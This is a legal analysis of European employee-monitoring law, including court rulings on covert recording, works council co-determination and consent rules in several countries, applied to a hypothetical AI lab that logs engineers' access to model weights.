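In *Bărbulescu v Romania*, decided six weeks after the keylogger ruling, the employer had recorded a sales engineer's chats for about a week, including messages to his brother and fiancée. The European Court of Human Rights did not ban such monitoring. It listed what national courts must examine:

- whether the employer gave clear notice in advance that it might monitor communications, and how;
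- how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered content or only the flow of messages, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results;
- what reasons the employer had, with weightier ones needed for reading content;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what the monitoring led to for the employee, and whether the employer used the results for the stated aim;
- what safeguards the employee had, especially against an employer reading content without prior notice.

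The employee must also be able to have a court review the monitoring. The judgment was against the state, not the employer, so Schreiner goes too far in reading it as declaring the surveillance unlawful and the evidence unusable.

Notice comes first on this list, but monitoring without it can still be lawful. In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), a supermarket manager noticed that stock and sales did not match, and monthly losses eventually passed €20,000. The company put visible cameras at the doors and hidden ones above the tills, and told staff only about the visible ones. After ten days it had footage of thefts and began dismissing employees. The Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, ruled by 14 votes to 3 that the company had not violated their privacy. The company had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, the losses were large, the tills were open to the public, and few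 people watched the footage before the employees learned of it. The judges warned that the slightest suspicion of theft would not justify covert recording.

The supermarket in the Spanish case did not know who was stealing. Germany's Federal Labour Court has accepted hidden cameras where suspicion fell on a clearly limited group rather than one person, but its keylogger rule is stricter and requires suspicion against the employee being recorded. The Spanish ruling doesn't relax that rule, because the European Convention on Human Rights sets only a minimum level of protection. The ruling would also be a poor precedent for keyloggers, which capture far more than a camera pointed at a till.

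### When courts use unlawful recordings

The data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg announced on the day of the keylogger ruling that data from illegal spy software cannot prove a ground for dismissal (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, *Bundesarbeitsgericht*, 2017). Hogan Lovells likewise said that courts generally exclude evidence that breaches data protection law. GÖRG was more cautious, noting that German civil law has no blanket ban on illegally obtained evidence, so courts weigh each case.

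Later rulings support GÖRG. In the 2019 laptop case, the Federal Labour Court held that a court need not exclude data that the employer obtained and used lawfully. The fuel spreadsheet would have remained usable even if the examiners had looked at other files unlawfully or the employer had breached the works council's rights.

The court went further on 29 June 2023, in case 2 AZR 296/22. A foundry accused a worker of coming in for an extra shift, leaving before it began and still taking the pay. Its evidence included footage from a visible camera at the gate. The court held that an employer can use such footage to prove deliberate misconduct even if it broke data protection rules in recording or storing it, unless the open surveillance itself seriously violated fundamental rights. In October 2026, ntv's *Unzulässig überwacht* still summed up the position with a German saying that data protection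 does not protect wrongdoing. In 2024, a labor appeal court in Lower Saxony asked the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final word, how far the GDPR limits a court's own use of such data.

If Larkfield kept its access event log a few months too long, a German court would probably still use it as evidence against an engineer who had deliberately copied weights. The court would probably not use a keystroke log recorded without suspicion, because recording it would be such a serious intrusion.

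An employer that wins the dismissal case can still be fined or sued for damages if the monitoring was unlawful. In July 2024 the Federal Labour Court awarded €1,500 to an employee after detectives watched him during sick leave without sufficient reason and noted how he walked.

Other countries treat such evidence differently. In comments printed with Schreiner's case report, an Austrian lawyer expects Austria's Supreme Court would find the keylogger unlawful but probably still allow the evidence. An Italian lawyer cites a 2005 judgment in which a Milan appeal court refused to let an employer use data from a similar program to justify a dismissal.

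### An unusual download in Munich

Engineer u-2291, who works for Larkfield in Munich, copies one weight file to a personal folder. Six days later, on Monday 23 November 2026, the engineer reads and copies eleven more within two hours. Each read has approval and the stated reason "eval rerun". The twelve copies total 578 gigabytes, or 30% of the model.

The rule triggers an alert when any of the forty engineers reads more than ten files in a day, so Larkfield needs no suspicion to run it. The analyst who handles the alert sees only a code. The Federal Labour Court accepted a similar arrangement in a 2016 case described by Middel, in which a bus company recorded harsh braking and speeding under codes. If a driver had not agreed to be identified, the company linked the data to that driver only when the results were far from the average. If Larkfield's evaluation schedule had contained a test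 that needed eleven files, the matter would have ended at this stage.

It contains none. Larkfield now looks up the engineer's name and suspends their access to the weights, which protects the model without collecting anything more about them. The security lead writes down the facts and the innocent explanations that are still possible, such as an unscheduled test or an AI agent running under the engineer's account. The facts probably amount to an initial suspicion that the engineer broke the rules on copying, but they are weaker evidence of a planned theft.

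The next step is an open check. Two members of the security team explain the problem to the engineer, take the laptop, copy its disk and ask which files are private. They then search the personal folder and the record of outgoing transfers. Under the 2019 ruling they could do this even on weaker grounds. If they find all twelve copies and no transfer, the engineer may get a warning, and Larkfield returns to its normal logging.

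Covert recording would be defensible only if the facts were different. Suppose that before anyone has spoken to the engineer, Larkfield's leak scanner flags an email from the work account offering an outsider "a sample". Larkfield now has a concrete suspicion of a crime, since Germany's trade secrets act punishes employees who pass on secrets for personal gain. It also has some reason to think an open check would fail, because copies may already be somewhere it cannot search and the engineer could warn the buyer.

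Larkfield could then secretly record the engineer's sessions on the weight servers. But it would have to restore access for someone it suspects of theft, so it should first replace the real weights with dummy files. A keystroke log on the work laptop would come last, limited to company programs, with passwords filtered out. It would probably add little once Larkfield has the email and the session recording. The company should also call the police at this stage, who can get a warrant to search a home or a private phone.

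| Step | What Larkfield writes down | When the step ends |
|---|---|---|
| Alert under a code | The rule that fired, the entries viewed and who viewed them | A scheduled job explains the reads |
| Name and suspended access | The facts pointing to this engineer, the suspected breach and the innocent explanations still open | Someone explains the reads, or the open check begins |
| Open check | The reason given to the engineer, the files named as private and the files opened | Larkfield has accounted for every copy |
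| Covert session recording | The facts suggesting a crime, why an open check would fail, who approved the recording and its end date | The suspicion is settled either way, or five working days have passed |
| Keystroke log | Why the session recording was not enough, which programs it covers and what it filters out | Larkfield has the missing fact, or two working days have passed |

German law requires the employer to document the facts behind a suspected crime, but it doesn't set a fixed number of days for recording, so the limits in the table are cautious choices. Larkfield should extend a limit only if it has a new fact, since finding nothing for five days is a reason to stop. Afterwards it should delete whatever has no bearing on the suspicion. It should also tell the engineer about the recording as soon as this no longer endangers the investigation, so that the engineer can ask a court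 to review it.

### Thefts that come before any suspicion

An engineer who has never done anything unusual can steal weights once, and a lab that starts recording only after it suspects someone will have no recording of that theft. This is a fair objection to requiring suspicion first. It is more serious for weights than for fuel or groceries because a lab cannot get a copied model back, while a supermarket can absorb five months of stock losses before it installs cameras.

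The objection is weaker against the system as a whole, because the approval rule, the traffic cap, the access event log and the alert on unusual reading don't depend on suspicion. In the Munich example they detect the engineer on the night of the bulk copying.

A thief who copies one file a week, always with approval and a plausible reason, is harder to catch. Such a thief has the whole model after forty weeks without triggering the alert or giving grounds for suspicion. Larkfield can respond with random checks, which German courts have allowed for browser history. If it picks 10% of all copy commands at random and asks what happened to each copy, a thief who needs forty separate copies has about a 1.5% chance of never being picked (0.9 to the power of 40) and a 12% chance of getting halfway without being picked. This assumes the checker can spot a false explanation, which won't always be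 the case. The same check has only a 10% chance of catching a thief who takes everything with a single command, but that thief would hit the traffic cap.

Waiting for suspicion is too late with an administrator who can switch off the cap and alter the logs, which is another reason to record the use of those powers openly from the start. The objection that suspicion comes too late is much weaker for the other engineers. Larkfield would have to record all of them all the time to catch every first theft with covert or keystroke recording, and the court compared that kind of surveillance to a hidden camera when a company used it on a single web developer.

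## German works councils and the right to co-determine monitoring

In Germany, a log that complies with the GDPR can still be unlawful if the employer bypasses the works council. Where employees have elected a council, section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act (*Betriebsverfassungsgesetz*, 1972) gives it a right of co-determination over technical devices intended to monitor employees' behavior or performance. The employer may not introduce or use such a device without the council's agreement or a binding ruling that replaces it. At Larkfield, the rule covers all four levels of recording, including the access event log.

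### What counts as a monitoring device

Labor courts have read the word "intended" broadly since the 1970s. As Hornung and Lurtz (2018) explain in their guidelines for works agreements, a device need only be objectively suitable for monitoring, even if the employer does not want to monitor anyone. An employer who logs file access only to catch thieves therefore needs the council's agreement, just as one who wants to track late arrivals does.

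*Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2024), a decision of Germany's Federal Labour Court, shows how far the right to co-determine monitoring extends. A clothing store with more than 200 employees planned to use about 34 headsets, which put everyone wearing one into a single conference call. The court held that the conversations counted as monitoring even though the system could not record them, because managers could listen in at any time and recognise voices, and an employee who took the headset off would draw attention. An online portal also showed when each headset had connected. The court did not count this as monitoring, because employees took headsets at random from a shared pool each day and nobody could trace one to a person.

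The court requires that the device itself do at least part of the monitoring, by collecting, storing or processing data automatically. The law gives the council a say because employees often cannot tell that a system is collecting data about them and usually cannot avoid it.

Ordinary office software falls under the rule too. In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2022), a case about Microsoft's Office 365, the employer did not dispute this. A central administrator could produce usage reports and event logs, and see when each user was online. GÖRG's *IT co-determination updates* (2024) lists a similar decision on Excel. In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Mitbestimmung bei Einrichtung und Betrieb einer Facebookseite* (2016), a company's Facebook page qualified because visitors could post comments about how employees behaved.

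The Bundesarbeitsgericht decided in December 2013 that a works council had no right of co-determination over the use of Google Maps to check an employee's mileage claim, making it one of the few programs to fall outside that right. A branch manager who thought the claim was too high had looked up the distance, and the employee later received a formal warning. The court reasoned that the manager did the checking and the program only supplied a distance.

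Larkfield's access event log is a much easier case than a headset because every line includes a user ID. A daily total of data read by all forty engineers would normally fall outside the rule. The court makes an exception where pressure on a group reaches its individual members, as it did for six to eight workers who shared a piece rate, but Larkfield does not tie pay to the number of files the team reads.

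Employers have found some support in the Federal Administrative Court, which decides disputes about staff councils in the public sector. In May 2023 it ruled on social media pages run by a pension insurer and a university hospital, under provisions very similar to section 87(1) no. 6. According to GÖRG, the court required a sufficient likelihood that the system would store enough about staff to put them under real "monitoring pressure", and found none in either case. GÖRG thought the labor courts might follow, but fourteen months later the headset decision repeated the old test of objective suitability. Larkfield is a private company, so its disputes would go to the labor courts. The narrower test would probably not help it either, because an engineer who leaves 600 entries a month has good reason to feel watched.

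### From first notice to binding ruling

Larkfield has to approach the council while it is still planning the logs. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's overview, describes duties that are much the same for other monitoring systems. The employer must explain the system, its purpose and its effects before making final decisions, give the council the documents it needs, and pay for an outside expert if the council needs one. The law presumes this need when an employer introduces AI, according to a teaching case from Ruhr-Universität Bochum. Larkfield could therefore hardly refuse an expert if it wanted AI software to search the logs. Once the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, an employer will also have to inform the council before using such a system at work.

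If the two sides agree, they sign a works agreement, which binds the employer and applies directly to the employees at that workplace. It does not apply to senior executives, whom the council does not represent, so Larkfield would have to settle separately what it records about the head of its German subsidiary.

If the talks fail, either side can turn to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides choose a neutral chair together or, if they can't agree, ask the labor court to appoint one. In a case about recording working hours published by Arbeitsgerichtsbarkeit Bayern, the Bavarian labor courts' service, the court of first instance thought two members per side were enough. The committee first votes without the chair. If that produces no majority, the members discuss the matter again and hold a second vote that includes the chair. If the two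 sides are still split, the chair's vote decides what Larkfield may log. The employer pays the committee's costs.

The committee's ruling has the same force as a works agreement. Either side has two weeks to challenge it in court for exceeding the committee's discretion. A ruling that breaks the law is invalid even if nobody objects in time.

An employer that introduces a monitoring tool without the works council's agreement risks an injunction. Covington warns that a labor court can stop the employer from introducing the tool or suspend one already in use, and can decide that employees did not have to follow instructions based on it. But the council has to act quickly and precisely, as the one at a German airport with about 1,800 employees learned.

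In autumn 2017 an airport was investigating suspected crimes, including by one of its managing directors. It copied emails from the mailboxes of managers and other employees and passed them to an auditing firm and a law firm. Its works council demanded the names of the employees concerned, the destruction of the data at both firms and a ban on any repeat. The Bundesarbeitsgericht rejected all three demands in *Mitbestimmung* (2021). The council had already exercised its right of co-determination when it approved the email system under a 2010 framework agreement, which banned checks on behavior and performance except to prevent and uncover offences. The council did not need names to check whether the airport had kept to the agreement. The court refused to order the destruction of the data because a council can demand an end to an unlawful situation but cannot have its consequences undone.

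Once Larkfield has handed its logs to outside reviewers, the council cannot use its co-determination right to get them back, although individual engineers may still be able to demand deletion under the GDPR. The council therefore has to get any protection it wants into the agreement before the first transfer.

### Offices without a council and systems run from California

A German workplace has a works council only if its employees elect one. They may do so if at least five permanent employees are entitled to vote and at least three of those are eligible to stand. Larkfield's 12 engineers would meet this condition on their own, but a workplace with 20 or fewer voters elects only one council member. Suppose the whole Munich office has 60 employees and they elect a council of five.

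Without a works council, Larkfield could introduce its logs without negotiating, and nobody would have the right to block a badly designed system in advance. It would still need a legal ground, a DPIA and proper notice to staff. Hurrying to install everything before the first council election would gain Larkfield little because, according to Covington, a newly elected council can claim co-determination over systems already running.

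The council keeps its rights even though Larkfield's parent company runs the logging system from California. In the headset case, the court held that German co-determination applied even though an IT team in Dublin maintained the system for the whole group. However, because of the Dublin team's role, the right belonged to the company-level council, which represents all of a company's German workplaces. The store's own council had brought the case, and it lost for that reason.

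A company-level council is responsible only if a matter affects several workplaces and there is a compelling need for a single set of rules. The employer's wish for uniformity or lower costs is not enough. In the Office 365 case, the need was technical because one administrator could check users at every site and nobody could restrict that function to certain sites. The court also refused to divide the matter between councils. An employer that negotiates with the wrong council does not get a valid agreement.

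The Munich council is responsible as long as Larkfield has only one German workplace. If Larkfield opened a Berlin office and the staff there elected a council, the two councils would have to form a company-level council. That council would take over the negotiations because one system in California logs both offices. If a group includes several German companies, the right can move up to the group level. The Bundesarbeitsgericht (2012) accepted this for a group-wide system.

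The German subsidiary signs the agreement with the works council, but its parent company in California holds the logs. Before the subsidiary promises that no manager will search them, it needs a written commitment from the parent that nobody there will search them either.

### What a works agreement cannot permit

For decades, a German employer could treat a works agreement as permission to process data that the law otherwise protected. In a 1986 decision on telephone records, reproduced by Haufe, the Federal Labour Court held that a works agreement or conciliation ruling could depart from the data protection act even to employees' disadvantage. Labor courts continued to allow employers and councils some flexibility under the GDPR, according to CMS's *European Court of Justice*.

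The Court of Justice of the European Union ended this in *MK v K GmbH* (2024), case C-65/23. The claimant chaired the company's works council, as the Bundesarbeitsgericht (2022) noted when it referred the case. Heuking's *Damages under the GDPR due to testing of cloud-based HR Software* (2025) reports that the company planned in 2017 to introduce Workday, a cloud-based personnel system, throughout its group. To test it, the company sent employee data to another group company. A provisional works agreement allowed the transfer of details such as names, workplaces and business phone numbers, but the company also sent salaries, home addresses and tax numbers.

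Article 88 of the GDPR allows works agreements to contain more specific rules for the workplace. The EU court held that these rules must still respect the regulation's general principles and its requirements for a legal ground. Employers' and councils' knowledge of the workplace does not entitle them to apply a looser standard of necessity, and national courts must be able to review their judgment in full.

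The case then went back to Germany. On 8 May 2025 the Bundesarbeitsgericht awarded the claimant €200 plus interest, of the €3,000 he had sought. According to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the German court found that sending data beyond what the agreement allowed was not necessary for a legitimate interest, and that the damage was his loss of control over the data. It did not have to decide whether the agreement itself complied with the GDPR, because he had stopped disputing the data it covered. Conventus Law asked whether the German court had missed the chance for a landmark ruling.

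At €200 each, damages for the 12 Munich engineers would total €2,400, which would hardly deter a lab. It matters more to Larkfield that the council's signature does not make keystroke logging lawful. The agreement must still stay within the GDPR's limits.

German constitutional law sets another limit. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2017), case 1 ABR 46/15, concerned an insurer with 38 claims offices. In June 2012 a conciliation committee approved "workload statistics" that recorded each claims handler's closed cases, backlog, number and length of phone calls, and time spent on follow-up work. Software compared the figures with the team average every week. If a handler deviated by more than a set margin, often 10% or 20%, the team leader saw the figures and might call the handler in for a talk.

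Under the committee's safeguards, only the direct superior could see an individual's figures, access to reports ended after 12 or 26 weeks, and the insurer had to delete all personal data within 400 days. The court still struck the ruling down as a serious and disproportionate intrusion into employees' personality rights. Deleting old figures did not relieve the pressure, because new ones arrived every week. The court also doubted that the statistics measured workload, since they ignored how difficult a case was. It mentioned milder options, such as spot checks or a limited survey at offices whose productivity stood out.

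Larkfield would come close to this case if it gave every engineer a weekly "insider risk" score based on how far their commands differed from the team's average. Using codes and short deletion periods would probably not fix the problem. An alert when someone reads more than ten weight files in a day is different because it responds to one kind of event and does not rate anyone's work.

One of the court's criticisms does apply to the alert. The claims handlers were under more pressure because they could not tell whether they had crossed the threshold. Larkfield has good reason to keep its thresholds from a potential thief, but it can show them to the council, whose members by law must not disclose business secrets that the employer has marked as confidential.

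### The council's limited say over data protection

A council can insist on rules about monitoring, but probably not on rules about data protection as such. The Hesse Regional Labour Court ruled against a right to insist on data protection rules on 5 December 2024, in a dispute about a personnel system called "HCM – People Engine". The council had challenged a works agreement imposed by a conciliation committee because it lacked data protection provisions. GÖRG's *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025) explains that the court considered the GDPR's rules conclusive. The employer and the council may add to them voluntarily, but neither the council nor the committee can force the employer to do so. CMS's *EuGH* likewise concludes that nothing in the Workday ruling gives councils such a right.

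GÖRG recommends limiting agreements to a description of the system, its purposes, access rights, links to other systems and possible monitoring. In practice, it is hard to separate data protection rules from rules about monitoring. A rule that deletes log entries after a year is a data protection rule, but a council could reasonably argue that it is also about monitoring, because it determines how far back a manager could check an engineer's hours. Larkfield would waste time disputing this, since the GDPR requires it to set a deletion period anyway.

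Germany's federal statute on employee data has offered little further guidance since the EU Court of Justice ruled on a Hesse provision in March 2023 (case C-34/21). The dispute arose after the state's education ministry introduced livestreamed lessons without asking teachers for consent. National rules on employee data must be more specific than the GDPR and contain suitable safeguards, for example on monitoring systems. Courts must generally disregard a provision that merely permits whatever is necessary for the employment relationship.

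According to ILN, an international network of law firms, the Federal Labour Court held in May 2023 that section 26 of the Federal Data Protection Act was inapplicable for the same reason. The section's sentence on investigating suspected crimes is more detailed than its general clause and may be more likely to remain applicable.

The federal government planned to fill the gap with an employee data act. It published an outline in April 2023. A ministerial draft followed in October 2024 and proposed rules on open and covert monitoring and on AI in personnel decisions. The governing coalition broke up the next month, before the draft reached parliament. The reform that Covington expected in July 2026 concerns works councils instead, so Larkfield has no reason to design its logs around the 2024 draft.

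### An agreement for the Munich engineers

Larkfield and its council could agree on the following terms. They cover the points on GÖRG's list and add some that the council probably could not have enforced.

1. Larkfield logs access to weight files to detect and investigate unauthorised copying. It does not use the logs to assess performance, attendance or working hours.
2. The access event log covers every read of a weight file. The command log covers only the servers that hold weights, and Larkfield keeps it sealed except for alerts, investigations and random checks of copy commands. Session recording covers two administrators while they use emergency powers. Larkfield does not record keystrokes unless there is a concrete suspicion against a particular person and it has followed the steps in Annex A.
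3. Five named security analysts may search the logs. They see codes in place of user and laptop numbers. Managers and the personnel department have no access. The system records each search, and the council may inspect that record.
4. Annex B lists the automatic alerts and their thresholds. Only council members without access to weights may read it.
5. Two keyholders, one chosen by Larkfield and one by the council, must both agree before anyone links a code to a name. Each has a deputy, and nobody decides about their own entries. If the keyholders have not agreed within one working day, an outside lawyer named in Annex C decides. Larkfield may lock an account under its code at any time.
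6. Larkfield deletes access events after 12 months, commands after 90 days and session recordings after 30 days. It may keep entries that it needs for an open investigation until the case ends.
7. Larkfield may show coded entries to an outside reviewer. It first tells the council who the reviewer is, which fields the reviewer will see and why. The reviewer's contract forbids attempts to identify anyone and requires the reviewer to follow this agreement and delete all copies after the review. Names require a decision under clause 5.
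8. If Larkfield has evidence that someone is copying weights without permission, it may record the sessions of the accounts concerned on the weight servers for up to 72 hours. It informs the council on the next working day.
9. New log fields, new search software and new recipients require the council's agreement. Both sides review the agreement every year.
10. The parent company has confirmed in writing that it will follow these terms for all entries about employees in Munich.

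The fifth clause will probably worry a security team most, because it lets someone outside the company's chain of command delay the release of a name. But the team can protect the weights without a name. It could have locked engineer u-2291's account on Monday evening and asked the keyholders for the name on Tuesday morning. A delay would matter more if Larkfield wanted to know quickly whether the person was still in the building with a copy of the weights on a laptop. The two sides could agree on a shorter deadline for such cases.

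The airport's framework agreement contains models for two of the clauses. It required the employer to make outside firms contractually bound by existing agreements, and it allowed the employer to act immediately against security threats if it informed the council promptly afterwards. The agreement also gave the council access to the IT systems on request, but Larkfield would be unwise to allow this for systems that hold weights. The record of searches gives the council most of the information it needs to check compliance.

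Despite the first clause, a court can admit a log entry that happens to expose a false time sheet, and according to GÖRG a council cannot insist on a ban on evidence. The council can still hold Larkfield to its promise not to look for false time sheets.

### Whether the council's role is worth the delay

Employers complain mainly about how long co-determination takes. GÖRG writes that negotiations over IT systems typically last months and that overloaded agreements create bureaucracy that makes Germany a weaker business location. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked parliament to limit co-determination to cases in which an employer actually uses data to monitor behavior or performance. Covington reports that the governing coalition wants employers' associations and unions to propose ways to introduce AI at work faster while respecting works councils' rights.

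A lab can make a stronger complaint about delay than most companies can. A delayed personnel system costs money, but a delay in logging the servers that hold model weights might let someone steal a model unnoticed. If Larkfield had to choose between running those servers without logs for six months and ignoring the council, the council's right would be hard to defend.

Larkfield can usually avoid that choice by keeping the weights away from Munich until the council has approved the access event log. Its engineers there would lose some working time, but the weights would be no less safe. The council could approve this first log in a short provisional agreement and discuss command logs and session recording afterwards. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Einführung und Anwendung von Office 365* describes a publishing and printing company that agreed on a similar staged introduction in 2018. The problem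 is harder if the engineers already have access and a new threat calls for new logging at once, so the agreement needs an emergency clause from the start.

Bitkom's proposal would bring the council in too late. By the time a manager decides to use the access event log as an attendance record, the log may already contain a year of entries, and engineers may not find out that anyone has looked. The council can prevent such use only if it has a say when the employer sets up the log and decides who may open it.

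German employers have given works councils reason for suspicion. According to an introduction to employee data protection on the website LabourNet (2021), the meat processor Tönnies used about 200 cameras to watch its staff, including in the canteen and changing rooms. At another company, managers discussed named employees' illnesses, medication and psychotherapy at a "round table". The works council was represented there, so a council's involvement does not guarantee restraint. A conciliation committee's neutral chair does not guarantee it either. Such a committee approved the insurer's workload statistics, and the council needed almost five years to have them struck down.

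Nobody else is well placed to do the works council's job. An individual engineer can hardly refuse monitoring, and a data protection authority usually hears about a system only after someone complains. Council members know that a two-hour gap in the logs on a Thursday may be a medical appointment, which a security analyst in San Francisco may never consider. They know less about how thieves steal model weights, but an expert paid for by the employer can help with that.

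How long the talks last also depends on what the employer asks for. There is little to negotiate over an access event log that covers 12 people, has a narrow purpose and is closed to managers. If Larkfield asked to record every session of all 12 engineers, the talks could easily take months, and the two sides would spend most of that time on a measure that the GDPR probably does not allow.

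## Consent and consultation rules in France, Italy, the Netherlands, Austria and Switzerland

Larkfield could not simply reuse its Munich agreement in other countries. Suppose it opens offices in Paris, Milan, Amsterdam, Vienna and Zurich, each with 60 employees, ten of whom can read the weights. The GDPR applies to the first four, while Switzerland has its own data protection act. In all five countries, Larkfield has to involve staff or their representatives before it starts logging. Their power ranges from a right to be heard in Zurich to a veto in Vienna that no conciliation board can override.

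### France: consultation with a deadline

French companies with at least 50 employees must inform and consult their social and economic committee, the elected staff body, before deciding to introduce any means of monitoring employees' activity. French Business Law's *Article L2312-38* gives this Labour Code rule in French and English. The committee has one month to give its opinion, or two if it calls in an expert. Larkfield may introduce its logs even if the committee objects or lets the deadline pass.

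An excessive log is unlawful even if the employer has consulted the committee and the committee supports it. LégiSocial, a French employment law site, points to another rule in the code, which requires any restriction on employees' rights to be justified by the nature of the task and proportionate to the aim. Routine keystroke capture would fail that test.

All four levels of recording require consultation, including the access event log. In December 2019 the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil and employment cases, ruled on a very similar record. A bank had a tracing tool for internal controls and risk management that could also list every account an employee had looked at. The bank used it to check whether one employee was opening the accounts of other people's clients. The court held that the bank should have consulted its works council about this use, and excluded the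 evidence. Since November 2020 the court's employment chamber has let judges admit unlawful evidence if it is indispensable and the intrusion is proportionate. In November 2021 it applied this test to monitoring that an employer had introduced without consulting the works council, so an employer no longer loses such evidence automatically.

Starting before the consultation ends is riskier, because a court can suspend the tool. In February 2025 the court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to stop using new AI applications until it had finished consulting its committee. The company argued that it was only running a pilot, but the court treated the pilot as the first stage of the rollout because employees were already using the applications. Larkfield would make the same mistake if it tested its command log on the ten Paris engineers before the consultation ended. Obstructing the committee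 is also a criminal offence, with a fine of up to €7,500.

A lab worried about delay is better off in Paris than in Munich, because in Paris it knows from the start when the wait will end. It can keep the model weights away from the Paris office for that month or two.

### Italy: whether a weight log records "access"

Article 4 of Italy's Workers' Statute (1970, reformed in 2015) covers equipment that can be used to monitor workers remotely. An employer may use it only for organisational or production needs, workplace safety or the protection of company assets. Preventing the theft of model weights clearly qualifies, but Larkfield first needs an agreement with the union representatives at the company or, if there are none or the talks fail, a permit from the labour inspectorate. According to Bollettino ADAPT's *Controlli a distanza, accordi sindacali e contrattazione di prossimità*, the inspectorate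 prefers an agreement.

The second paragraph of the article, as reproduced by the employers' association Assolombarda in *Art. 4 legge 300 del 1970*, contains two exemptions. An employer needs neither an agreement nor a permit for tools that employees use to do their work, or for tools that record "accessi" and "presenze" (access and attendance). Larkfield might try to rely on the second exemption, since an access event log records access in the ordinary IT sense.

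That reading probably fails. Buonpensiere (2026), commenting on a judgment of Italy's Court of Cassation, takes the exemption literally, as covering access to and attendance at the workplace, which a turnstile records. Larkfield's log records which files an engineer opens after arriving and how much data moves. Even if logging in to the weight server from home counted as entering the workplace, the exemption would cover the login and not the thirty reads that follow. Arguing that it counts would also be awkward for Larkfield, which promises never to use the log as an attendance record.

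The exemption for work tools is a little more promising, because engineers cannot do their jobs without the system that stores the weights. However, the system would work just as well without Larkfield's log. In 2016 the labour inspectorate applied a similar test to satellite trackers in company cars, which it generally considered an addition to the work tool unless the job was impossible without them. Sistema Ratio, an Italian professional publisher, notes that the data protection authority, the Garante, distinguishes operations such as "monitoring" and "filtering" from ordinary work tools. In a 2016 decision about a university, the Garante refused to count software as a work tool if it ran unnoticed in the background and constantly tracked internet or email use.

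The record of approvals has the strongest case for an exemption, since an engineer cannot open a weight file without requesting approval. A lab might defend keeping that record without a union agreement, but it would be unwise to keep the full access event log without one. Command logs and session recordings are even less likely to qualify for an exemption. A union agreement would not make routine keystroke capture lawful, because the GDPR still applies.

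Buonpensiere explains that even when a log is exempt, the employer may use its data for purposes connected with the employment relationship only if it has adequately told workers how the tools work and how it carries out checks. The employer must also comply with data protection law.

Larkfield cannot avoid the procedure by asking the ten Milan engineers to sign a form. Sistema Ratio cites criminal rulings from 2017 and 2019 under which even informed individual consent does not replace the agreement or permit. Some Court of Cassation rulings had accepted the consent of all the workers concerned, but Ricci rejects them. Workers may sign under pressure, and a consent form, unlike an agreement, does not settle how the employer may use the equipment. An employer that installs monitoring equipment without authorisation commits an offence punishable by a fine of up to €1,549 or up to a year of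 detention.

The agreement also has to mention any comparison with other records. Bellavista (2014) describes a case in which the unions had agreed to the collection of clocking-in times from staff badges, but the agreement did not cover matching these times against data from a barrier that the same badges opened. Larkfield has a good security reason for a similar comparison. If an engineer's account reads weights in the Milan office an hour after the engineer's badge left the building, someone else may be using the account. Larkfield has to ask the unions to agree to this check, and they would probably accept it if it were limited to alerts.

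Italian courts allow some targeted checks outside Article 4 once an employer has a well-founded suspicion. Since 2021 the Court of Cassation has limited this exception to data collected after the suspicion arose. Larkfield therefore could not run an unauthorised log for a year and then search it for a suspect's earlier downloads.

### The Netherlands: consent to the rules

Article 27 of the Dutch Works Councils Act requires an employer to get the works council's consent for any rules on processing the personal data of people who work in the business, according to Privacy-Web. The article separately requires consent for rules on systems intended or suitable for monitoring attendance, behaviour or performance. Larkfield's access event log and the three more detailed logs fall under both provisions. The article has no exemption for security.

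*Works council consent rights in the Netherlands (instemmingsrecht)* explains that an employer may not carry out a listed decision without the works council's prior approval. If the council refuses, the employer can ask a court for permission, which the court grants only if the refusal is unreasonable or the employer has compelling business reasons. Larkfield would have a strong case for the access event log, since it could hardly protect the weights without one, but a weak case for recording every session of all ten engineers.

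If an employer goes ahead without the works council's consent, the council can have a court declare the decision void. *Uw invloed op arbobeleid* (Roescher, 2019) explains this procedure for health and safety rules, which come under the same article. The council must object in writing within a month of learning about the decision, so keeping a log secret would not help Larkfield avoid an objection.

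Roescher also explains that the consent right covers measures an employer applies repeatedly to all staff or to a group. Larkfield therefore needs the council's consent for its standing procedure on alerts, names and laptop searches, but not each time it uses that procedure to investigate one engineer.

### Austria: a veto that depends on dignity

Austria has two consent rules, and an employer must determine which applies to each log. Section 96 of the Labour Constitution Act, reproduced in the Austrian legal database JUSLINE as *§ 96 ArbVG Zustimmungspflichtige Maßnahmen*, covers technical systems that monitor employees and "touch human dignity". Such a system has no legal effect without the works council's consent. JUSLINE's *RS Vwgh 1993/5/27 92/01/0927* summarises an Administrative Court ruling that excludes all conciliation in these cases, including compulsory conciliation. If the council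 refuses, the employer has to give up the system or change it until the council agrees, whereas in Germany the neutral chair of a committee can outvote the council.

Not every monitoring system touches dignity under Austrian law. According to JUSLINE's *RS OGH 2022/7/14 9ObA60/22x* (2022), the Supreme Court held in 2022 that a system's objective suitability for monitoring is not enough, although it would be in Germany. An Austrian court must examine the effect on dignity separately. Under the Administrative Court's test, as given in JUSLINE (1993), a check touches dignity if it is more intense than is typical and necessary for jobs of that kind. Gate checks can touch dignity, but having to wear a visible staff badge does not.

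By this test, the access event log probably does not touch dignity. People who handle something extremely valuable can expect a record of when they do so. The best argument against this is a 2002 Supreme Court ruling that a phone system touches dignity if it systematically records every number dialled from each extension. A works council had sued in 1999 to stop its employer from introducing a system that could produce reports on individual users, according to JUSLINE. Like the access log, those phone records contained no conversations. But they were more intrusive than a list of weight files, which shows only work, because they showed whom an employee talks to, including doctors and family. The ruling becomes more worrying if Larkfield uses 600 entries a month to reconstruct an engineer's day.

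A command log on the weight servers is a borderline case because it contains free text. Session recording almost certainly touches dignity, so the council could veto it even for the two administrators. Routine keystroke capture may go further and violate dignity, in which case the council's consent would not make it lawful.

A log that passes the dignity test usually still needs the works council's consent under section 96a (JUSLINE, *§ 96a ArbVG Ersetzbare Zustimmung*), which covers automated systems that process more than general details about employees and their qualifications. Under this section, a conciliation board can replace the council's consent, much as in Germany. Larkfield needs no consent if it uses the data only to fulfil duties under the law, a collective agreement or the employment contract. If the EU made weight-access logs compulsory, this exception could cover the required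 fields, but not extra ones.

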